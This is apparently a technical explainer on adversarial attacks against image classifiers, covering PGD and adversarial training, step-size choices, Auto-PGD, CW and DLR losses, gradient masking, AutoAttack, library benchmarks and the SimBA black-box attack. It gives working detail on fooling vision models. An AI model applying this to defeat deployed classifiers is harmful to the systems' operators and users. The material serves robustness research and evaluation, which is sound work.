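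Mądry and colleagues note that the conjecture doesn't exclude isolated, much higher peaks. A search from 100,000 points covers very little of a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and their published histograms show only five examples. The conjecture also doesn't cover attackers who use information other than gradients, or perturbations outside the set used in training. Some later papers omit these limits. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) presents the universality of PGD as already shown, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation.

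Their own tests supported the narrower claim. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, 20 steps on the cross-entropy loss left 45.8% accuracy, and 30 steps on a loss from Carlini and Wagner left 46.8%. But changing the loss can make a larger difference. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD, found on average 0.5–12.3% more adversarial examples with a new loss than with other losses, depending on the dataset and network. This attack is also first-order, so the result is a reason not to assume that a network that withstands standard PGD will withstand every gradient attack, though it doesn't refute a conjecture about the height of peaks in one loss.

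### Training against PGD

To train a network, Mądry and colleagues replace the clean images with PGD examples made against its current weights. Each update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Run PGD on the batch for a fixed number of steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed images.
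4. Change the weights to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch and make new examples.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale) for MNIST training, and 7 steps of 2 at ε = 8 (0–255 scale) for CIFAR-10 training. One run per image is enough in training because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. But with seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

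The third step in the list treats the perturbation as fixed, although the best perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If a single δ* maximises the loss, the gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at δ*:

∇_θ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The reason is that a tiny change in the weights moves the best perturbation only slightly, and near a maximum such a move hardly changes the loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because networks with piecewise-linear units are not differentiable everywhere and PGD returns an approximate local maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

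When similar training failed on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues later got results on MNIST that fit this suspicion. They started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked on them. Larger networks learned to withstand the attack. Network size may not be the whole explanation, because ImageNet also has a thousand classes and much larger images than MNIST.

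The robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and these set pixels below a threshold to zero. Thresholding works well for digits that are nearly pure black and white, because a perturbation has no effect on a pixel that stays below the threshold. But when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and trained it normally, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

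### Accuracy under white-box attack

For the MNIST network trained against PGD, the table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale) under attacks of increasing cost.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradient computations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0 | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4 |
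| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3 |

The strongest attack takes 50 times as many gradient computations as the 40-step run and lowers accuracy by another 3.9 points. Going from one run to twenty lowers accuracy more (2.5 to 2.8 points) than going from 40 steps to 100 (1.1 to 1.4 points). This is compatible with tightly clustered losses, because some starts succeed and others fail if an image's cluster spans the loss at which its label changes. Accuracy was still falling at 2,000 gradient computations, so 89.3% is best read as an upper limit on the network's robustness. That figure also applies only to L∞ perturbations, and PGD gave misleading results for the same network under an L2 budget.

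On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked two sizes of network after three kinds of training, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The wide network has ten times as many filters as the other in most of its layers. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
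| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM examples fail in the same way as Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network, but more severely. They classify FGSM images better than clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking, and PGD fools them on every image. Training on PGD examples gives much smaller differences between attacks, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one.

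Wang and Zhang trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same settings and got similar results, with accuracy of 57.0% under FGSM, 51.2% under 7 steps and 47.6% under 20. Using 100 steps from a single start lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. They also trained a network against only 2 steps of size 8, a weaker attack than 7 steps of size 2. Its accuracy under the 100-step attack was 46.2%, compared with 47.2% for the standard training, so the training attack evidently doesn't have to come very close to the inner maximum to be useful.

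### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed combination of four attacks, some gradient-based and some not. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for ε = 8/255 (0–1 scale), published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier.

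The 45.8% from 2017 and the later 75.28% are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure comes from 20 steps of PGD. According to the *RobustBench* abstract, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in almost all cases. Progress since 2017 is therefore probably somewhat larger than the difference between the two figures.

Plain PGD training has improved far less. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a fairly small network, PreActResNet-18, trained against 10-step PGD keeps 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. Much of the leaderboard's gain must therefore come from something other than PGD training alone. Bunzel's catalogue records two likely contributors, network architecture and extra training data, but doesn't separate their effects on robust accuracy.

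## Step size, iterations and loss: what makes a gradient attack succeed or fail

PGD requires choosing a step size α, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Published settings often come with little justification, but simple arithmetic shows whether an attack can use its whole perturbation budget.

### Can the steps reach the edge of the budget?

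T steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Tα. An attack that starts at the clean image must move a pixel value by ε to reach the edge of an L∞ budget. From a random start, the distance can be as much as 2ε, from one edge to the other.

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. They describe this number of steps as a heuristic, large enough to reach the edge of the budget and small enough to keep the computation manageable. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at many budgets using 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, so that an attack could reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a library of attacks for PyTorch and gives example calls for each one. The table compares these settings with the distance an attack may need to cover. Budgets are L∞ except in the last row.

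| Setting | Start | ε | α | Steps | Distance covered | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | clean image | 4 (0–255) | 1 | 5 | 1.25ε | ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues | clean image | 8 (0–255) | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε | ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues | clean image | 16 (0–255) | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε | ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | random | 0.3 (0–1) | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε | 2ε |
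| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | random | 8 (0–255) | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | random | 8 (0–255) | 2 | 20 | 5ε | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, varying budgets | random | any | 2.5ε/100 | 100 | 2.5ε | 2ε |
| Kim, iFGSM example | clean image | 4 (0–255) | 1 | 4 | ε | ε |
| Kim, PGD example | clean image | 8 (0–255) | 4 | 2 | ε | ε |
| Kim, L2 PGD example | clean image | 1.0 (0–1) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4ε | ε |

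Kurakin and colleagues' rule leaves little room for mistakes. A step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, because another is needed to undo it. At ε = 16, a pixel value can move the wrong way only twice and still reach the edge. The same is true at ε = 128, where the attack runs for 132 steps. This may partly explain why iFGSM stopped improving at large budgets, but it can't be the whole reason, because the least-likely-class attack used the same settings and almost always succeeded.

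The seven steps used in CIFAR-10 training cover 14 of the 16 units between the two edges, so a value that starts within 2 units of one edge cannot reach the other. With uniform noise, one value in eight starts too far from the edge in any given direction. The same calculation gives one in three on MNIST, but most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. A black pixel can only move between 0 and 0.3, so steps that cover 0.4 are enough to reach either end.

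Kim's L2 example can use at most 40% of its budget. The calls show how to use the library and are not recommended settings, but anyone who copied this one would be testing at an effective budget of 0.4 instead of 1.0.

### Steps that are too long or too short

An attack can take enough steps to cover the distance and still fail. A sign step moves each pixel value by exactly α unless clipping shortens the step or the derivative is zero, so the attack cannot settle on a peak that lies between two values it steps to. Suppose that the loss for a single value v is −(v − 0.3)², that v starts at 0, and that α = 0.25. The value goes to 0.25, then 0.5, then back to 0.25, and keeps alternating. It never gets closer than 0.05 to the peak. In general, the closer of the two values can be up to α/2 from the peak.

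This limitation doesn't matter when the highest loss is at a corner of the cube, as it is for the toy loss in the earlier sections. With α = 2ε, each step moves every pixel value with a nonzero derivative to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack visits only corners. Croce and Hein call PGD with such a large step an "informed random search".

With short steps, the attack may run out of iterations before it reaches the edge, or get stuck at a local maximum of the loss near the start. Extra iterations help only in the first case. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, and those did not give better final results. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

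On a network trained against PGD, the exact step size may matter little. Croce and Hein attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 (0–1 scale) with 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy was 44.93% with a step size of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε, so it varied by less than two points across a twentyfold range of step sizes.

### A different random step for every pixel

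*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) changes only the step size in PGD. At each iteration, the attack draws a separate step size for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2α. The average step size is still α and each iteration needs the same gradient computation, but the attack is less likely to repeat a cycle.

On the toy loss L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, the attack with α = 0.5 alternates between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Random steps stop this. For example, the first step might increase a by 0.8 and b by 0.1. The derivatives at (0.8, 0.1) are 0.7 and −1.9, so the attack then increases a and decreases b until it reaches the highest corner at (1, −1).

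Chiang and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained networks that Mądry's group had released, using ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST (both on the 0–1 scale). The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | MNIST, 100 steps | MNIST, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.04 | 45.29 | 92.52 | 91.91 |
| WITCHcraft | 45.92 | 45.20 | 91.68 | 91.00 |

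On MNIST, 100 random-size steps fool the model more often than 500 fixed-size steps. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random sizes is 1.12 percentage points at 20 steps but only 0.09 at 100, or nine images out of 10,000. Chiang and colleagues also report averages over repeated runs in which the CIFAR-10 gap widens as the number of steps grows, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing gap in the table.

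Part of WITCHcraft's gain at 20 steps probably comes from the baseline's step size. In a separate comparison at 40 steps, Chiang and colleagues found that plain PGD also improved when they tuned α beyond Mądry and colleagues' choice. WITCHcraft still reached the lowest accuracy, at an average step of 3. Its advantage was clearest for large steps, and the randomness made almost no difference for very small ones.

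### Auto-PGD halves the step when progress stops

Croce and Hein took a different approach in Auto-PGD, which begins with very long steps and shortens them according to how the attack is going. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration has two parts. The first is an ordinary PGD step:

z_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α_k · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

The second combines that step with the previous move:

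x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 · (z_{k+1} − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

This carry-over from the previous move is called momentum. If a pixel value last moved by +4 and the new step is −4, the combined move is −3 + 1 = −2. If the new step is also +4, the move remains +4. Momentum therefore shortens moves that reverse direction and doesn't change moves that repeat the previous one.

The step size starts at α = 2ε, long enough to cross the whole cube. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

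1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving α, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. For a run of 100 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shorten because the attack first explores the whole budget and later refines its best point. If it halves α at every checkpoint, the final steps have size ε/64, or 0.125 for a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

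On the toy loss with α = 0.5, this rule breaks the cycle. If we ignore momentum, the attack alternates between two points where the loss is 0, so no step raises the loss and the first condition holds. The attack then halves α to 0.25 and restarts from (0, 0). From there it repeats the run in the iFGSM section, which reached the maximum of 3.5 in six steps.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so a longer run also explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss rose more slowly in long runs but ended higher, while fixed-step PGD levelled off at a lower value.

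They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to withstand L∞ attacks. The six versions combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum, and every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. The comparison favours PGD, because picking the best of six versions takes six times as much computation.

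Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger on average, leaving a mean accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the PGD version that most often did best. Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where PGD worked best with α = 2ε. Croce and Hein attribute this to defences that make the gradient unreliable, so that jumping between corners of the allowed region works better than following the gradient.

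### Which loss should the attack increase?

Changing the loss made a larger difference in the same experiments. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, the mean accuracy under PGD with momentum and α = ε/4 fell from 54.84% to 50.42%. This loss, often called the CW loss, is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

CW = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

The CW loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Because the loss has no softmax, its gradient does not vanish when the network is very confident. But the gradient depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical problems.

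Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the ratio. For example, if the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives 100, 60 and 20. The network still predicts the same label for every image, and the DLR is still −0.5, but the CW loss changes from −4 to −40, and the cross-entropy falls from about 0.018 to a number so small that 32-bit software would normally return zero.

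The table shows how much the loss matters on four CIFAR-10 networks. Every attack uses PGD with momentum, a step size of α = ε/4, 100 steps and five restarts. The budget ε is 0.031 (0–1 scale) for Atzmon and colleagues' network and 8/255 for the others. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, trained against PGD | 87.14 | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 |
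| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 78.94 | 40.21 | 50.03 |
| Wang and Zhang, the less robust of two networks | 92.82 | 69.06 | 65.76 | 48.62 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52 | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Cross-entropy works slightly better than the other two losses on the network trained against PGD. On Pang and colleagues' network, changing the loss lowers the apparent accuracy from 86% to less than 1%, with the same number of gradient computations. No loss is best on every network, but DLR's failures were less severe. When Croce and Hein compared the best attack for each loss, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

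Cross-entropy has an advantage against networks that use randomness when they classify. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary may return to the correct class on the next run. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability, so the error is more likely to persist. Croce and Hein tested six randomised networks at 8/255, and Auto-PGD lowered accuracy further with cross-entropy than with DLR on all six. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients computed at the same point for each step, because a single gradient also depends on the network's random choices.

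### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist near the input. PGD then fails, so the measured robust accuracy is high. Masking can be unintentional, and different causes need different remedies.

Atzmon and colleagues' network is the saturated CIFAR-10 defence from the iFGSM section, whose cross-entropy gradient is almost entirely zero. With that loss, all six versions of PGD left 78.94% accuracy, and so did Auto-PGD. Changing the step size cannot help where the gradient is zero, because it has no sign to follow, but changing the loss does help. Atzmon and colleagues evidently did not rely on cross-entropy PGD alone, since they reported 43.17% accuracy, close to the 40.22% that Croce and Hein found with a combination of attacks.

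Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network masks its gradients under an L2 budget. They attacked it with 100 PGD steps of size 2.5ε/100, enough to cross the whole ball, and found no adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5 (0–1 scale). That budget is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, and they note that perturbations of this size would change what the digit is. They then ran Brendel and colleagues' decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label. The network was much less robust against this attack than against PGD, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained network.

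The likely cause is the thresholding in the first layer. If a filter computes max(0, v − 0.3), its output and derivative are both 0 for every pixel value v below 0.3. PGD therefore gets no signal to raise a black pixel, even though raising it past 0.3 would change the output. An attack that tries larger changes and checks the resulting label can discover this. The problem matters far less under the L∞ budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used in training, because a black pixel cannot get past such a threshold.

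Wang and Zhang's defence shows how misleading a PGD evaluation can be. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks with a method that perturbs the labels as well as the images, and tested them with PGD of up to 100 steps. For the network in the table, they reported 66.9% accuracy at ε = 8/255, but Croce and Hein's combination of attacks reduced it to 26.93%. PGD was also more effective with larger steps, which is another sign of gradient masking. With the DLR loss and no momentum, it left 54.84% accuracy at α = ε/10, 49.01% at ε/4 and 35.15% at 2ε. Following the gradient in small steps evidently leads the attack to points where it gets stuck, which larger steps pass over. Label perturbation may have caused this, since Fu and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained with strong label smoothing.

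An attack without gradients would not have exposed this defence. Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches at random, left 66.77% accuracy on the same network. But it was the strongest single attack on a different defence, the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, in which each layer passes on only its k largest activations. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations are passed on, so the output can jump in a way the gradient doesn't predict. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (0–1 scale). PGD with cross-entropy left 34–36%, and Square Attack left 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

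Some failed attacks can be recognised without running a second one. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. When ε is 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that leaves 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 must therefore be failing.

### AutoAttack

Because masking takes several forms, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all of their settings in advance:

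- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- The targeted fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with 100 iterations for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

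An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The targeted version of DLR is included because it is usually stronger than restarting an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it did better than five untargeted runs for 35 of 36 networks. For one of those networks, accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, which may not be one it can reach within the budget.

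Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient computations per image.

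AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so ordinary PGD was nearly sufficient for this network, which had been trained against PGD. The serious errors came from networks on which PGD's loss or gradients failed, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether a network is one of these.

The attacks' individual results also support combining them. On the network where it did worst, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack for its fixed settings and varied attacks, running it on 1,024 validation images per network. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not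 as the strongest possible attack.

### PGD variants under the same limit on computation

AutoAttack's results can't be used to determine which method makes the best use of a given amount of computation, because its component attacks use different amounts. Cinà and colleagues therefore limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. For attacks that take a fixed ε, such as PGD, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it finds a range containing that value, then narrows the range by bisection. It runs the attack ten times, so each run has about 100 steps.

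They then plotted accuracy against ε for each attack and compared the area A under its curve with the area A* for the best result that any attack had found on each image. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks fool the network on every image. A score of 100% means that the attack found the smallest known perturbation every time. The next table gives L∞ scores on three of their five CIFAR-10 networks and the mean over all five. Each library ran with its default settings.

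| Attack and library | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained, extra generated data | k-winners-take-all | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| iFGSM, Foolbox | 98.4 | 98.0 | 83.5 | 94.6 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 95.9 | 81.9 | 93.2 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 91.2 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 88.6 | 97.8 | 80.9 | 89.4 |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0 | 97.9 | 81.7 | 89.1 |
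| PGD, ART | 77.4 | 96.8 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| FGSM, all libraries | 56.2 | 60.3 | 51.8 | 62.9 |

Auto-PGD performs best, and its advantage over iFGSM is largest on the k-winners-take-all network, where following the gradient is least reliable. On other networks, a well-implemented fixed-step attack comes close. No top-ranked attack in any norm used a fixed step size, which Cinà and colleagues take as confirmation that shrinking the step helps. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the leading attacks also differ in their losses, targets and use of momentum. On ImageNet, Foolbox's iFGSM scored 98%, one point higher than the best untargeted Auto-PGD.

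Scores often differ more between versions of the same attack than between different attacks. PGD scores 96.9% on the ordinary network in one library and 77.4% in another. iFGSM with an L2 budget has a mean score of 22.6% in ART and about 88% in Foolbox. For Auto-PGD, Cinà and colleagues traced two gaps to particular settings. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it uses up its allowed passes before trying smaller budgets, and its mean L∞ score is 77.5% instead of 97.5%. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version, which uses DLR, scored 97%. A robust accuracy "under PGD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the code, the loss, α, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

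## SimBA: attacking with output probabilities alone

An attacker who lacks the network's weights cannot compute a gradient, and estimating it one input value at a time takes thousands of queries even for a small image. SimBA instead tries random steps and uses the output probabilities to check whether each one helped. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if an image lies close to a decision boundary, the exact direction of the step matters little. Their implementation takes fewer than 20 lines of PyTorch code.

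### One random direction at a time

The attacker first chooses a step size η, which Guo and colleagues write as ε, and a set Q of directions. A direction q is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. The directions must be orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The simplest choice is one direction per pixel value, so adding ηq raises one colour value of one pixel by η.

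The attack then goes as follows:

1. Query the clean image, record the probability p_y of the true class, and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Draw a direction q at random from those in Q that the attack has not yet used.
3. Query x + δ + ηq. If p_y is lower than the recorded value, add ηq to δ, record the new value and go to step 6.
4. Otherwise query x + δ − ηq. If p_y is lower than the recorded value, subtract ηq from δ, record the new value and go to step 6.
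5. If neither sign lowers p_y, discard q and leave δ as it was.
6. Stop if the predicted label is no longer y. Otherwise return to step 2.

SimBA keeps any step that lowers the probability, however slightly, and takes the first sign that works without checking whether the other would work better. It never uses a direction twice, so if each direction changes a single pixel value, no value can change by more than η. The published pseudocode does not keep pixel values within the valid range, so an implementation has to clip them.

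The comparison in steps 3 and 4 needs precise scores. If a service rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, many single steps would not change the reported probability, and SimBA would discard directions that had helped. The same thing happens when a network is so confident that p_y rounds to exactly 1.

For a targeted attack, SimBA keeps a step if it raises p_t, the probability of the target class t, and stops when the predicted label is t. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in the untargeted attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the same two rules and still describes SimBA as a strong black-box baseline.

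### Why a step costs about 1.5 queries

When SimBA keeps a step, it has used one query if adding ηq worked, and two if only subtracting it worked. A random direction is about as likely to raise p_y as to lower it, so each case should occur about half the time, for an average of 1.5 queries. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the dataset and the network. The average would fall below 1.5 if both signs lower p_y in some directions, because the first attempt always works in those directions.

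A discarded direction always costs two queries. To see when this happens, let u be the slope of p_y along q and c its curvature. For a short step,

p_y(x + δ ± ηq) ≈ p_y(x + δ) ± ηu + ½η²c

If c were zero, one of the two signs would lower p_y whenever the slope was not zero. Both signs fail when c is at least 2|u|/η, because the upward curve then outweighs the slope. A smaller η makes this less likely, but each successful step then lowers p_y by less.

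### The norm grows with the square root of the number of steps

After T directions, the perturbation is

δ_T = η(s_1q_1 + s_2q_2 + … + s_Tq_T)

where s_t is +1 if SimBA added the direction, −1 if it subtracted it and 0 if it discarded it. The squared L2 norm is the product of this sum with itself, which contains a term η²s_ts_u(q_t · q_u) for every pair of directions. Two different directions are at right angles, so q_t · q_u = 0 and their term vanishes. A direction multiplied by itself gives 1. What remains is

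‖δ_T‖₂² = η²(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_T²) = kη²

where k is the number of steps that SimBA kept. Since k cannot exceed T, the L2 norm is at most η√T. Clipping to the pixel range can only make it smaller.

The proof depends on never drawing a direction twice. Two steps along the same direction would either cancel, which wastes queries, or add up to a squared length of 4η² instead of 2η².

SimBA has no built-in perturbation budget, but the formula implies that an attacker can stay within an L2 budget ε by stopping after (ε/η)² accepted steps. With η = 0.2 and ε = 5 (both on the 0–1 scale), that is 625 steps.

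A larger η reduces the number of queries but increases the size of the perturbation, so an attacker who pays per query would choose a larger η. Guo and colleagues found that the average fall in p_y is almost proportional to η. Halving η should therefore double the number of steps needed, from k to 2k, and make the final norm (η/2)√(2k), which is about 29% smaller.

### The toy loss in random order

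The two-variable loss from the earlier sections, L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, has only two directions to try, a and b. Here is SimBA with η = 1, starting at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. It keeps steps that raise L, which is equivalent to lowering p_y.

| Order | Query | Point (a, b) | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | add a | (1, 0) | 1 | keep |
| a first | add b | (1, 1) | −1.5 | reject |
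| a first | subtract b | (1, −1) | 3.5 | keep |
| b first | add b | (0, 1) | 0.5 | keep |
| b first | add a | (1, 1) | −1.5 | reject |
| b first | subtract a | (−1, 1) | 2.5 | keep |

After the initial query, either order takes three queries for two directions, an average of 1.5 per direction. SimBA never ends at (1, 1), where FGSM ended, because it checks the loss after each change. But only one order leads to the maximum of 3.5. If SimBA draws b first, it ends at the lower peak with no directions left, and the attacker can reach the maximum only by starting again and drawing the other order.

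With a step size of 0.5, the attack would stop even earlier. If it changes a first, it goes to (0.5, 0) and then (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 1 and it has already used both directions. PGD could continue from there because it can change the same pixel value many times.

### Single pixels or cosine waves

Images have so many pixel values that SimBA rarely runs out of directions, but many of them do little. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses to split an image into coarse and fine detail. For one colour channel of d × d pixels, the direction with frequencies j_1 and j_2 has the value

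q(i_1, i_2) = N_{j_1} N_{j_2} cos[π(i_1 + ½)j_1/d] cos[π(i_2 + ½)j_2/d]

at row i_1 and column i_2, where both count from 0. The factors N are √(1/d) for frequency 0 and √(2/d) for any other, which gives every direction a length of 1. When both frequencies are 0, the pattern is a uniform change in brightness. Low frequencies give broad, smooth waves, and high frequencies give fine ripples.

SimBA-DCT uses low frequencies first because of a result in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) added random noise of fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images, limiting the noise to the lowest fraction r of the frequencies along each axis. The noise fooled a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, most often at around r = 1/8 and least often when it included all frequencies. They suggest that networks learn to respond to low frequencies because those carry most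 of an image's content.

For a 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet image, r = 1/8 leaves 28 × 28 waves in each of three colour channels, or 2,352 directions out of 150,528. Having fewer directions explains only part of the benefit, because Guo, Frank and Weinberger cite a study in which perturbing only high frequencies did not give the same advantage.

Guo and colleagues then measured how p_y changes along random directions on a ResNet-50. At least one sign lowered p_y in 98% of low-frequency DCT directions, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions. The average decrease was also steeper for DCT, so SimBA-DCT should waste fewer queries and lower p_y more with each step it keeps.

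The two bases produce different perturbations. With η = 0.2, a single-pixel step changes one value by 51 on the 0–255 scale, which leaves a scattering of sharp dots as steps accumulate. A DCT step of the same L2 length changes every value in one colour channel by less than 0.5. If the attacker had to submit an 8-bit image, rounding would erase the first DCT step, but many accumulated steps would survive.

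A restricted basis may not contain an adversarial example. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this with a gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner on the same kind of network. This test avoids mistaking a poor search for a poor basis.

| Fraction r | Directions | Success (%) | Mean squared change (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all pixels) | 150,528 | 100.0 | 0.0000278 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100.0 | 0.0000694 |
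| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5 | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0 | 0.000156 |

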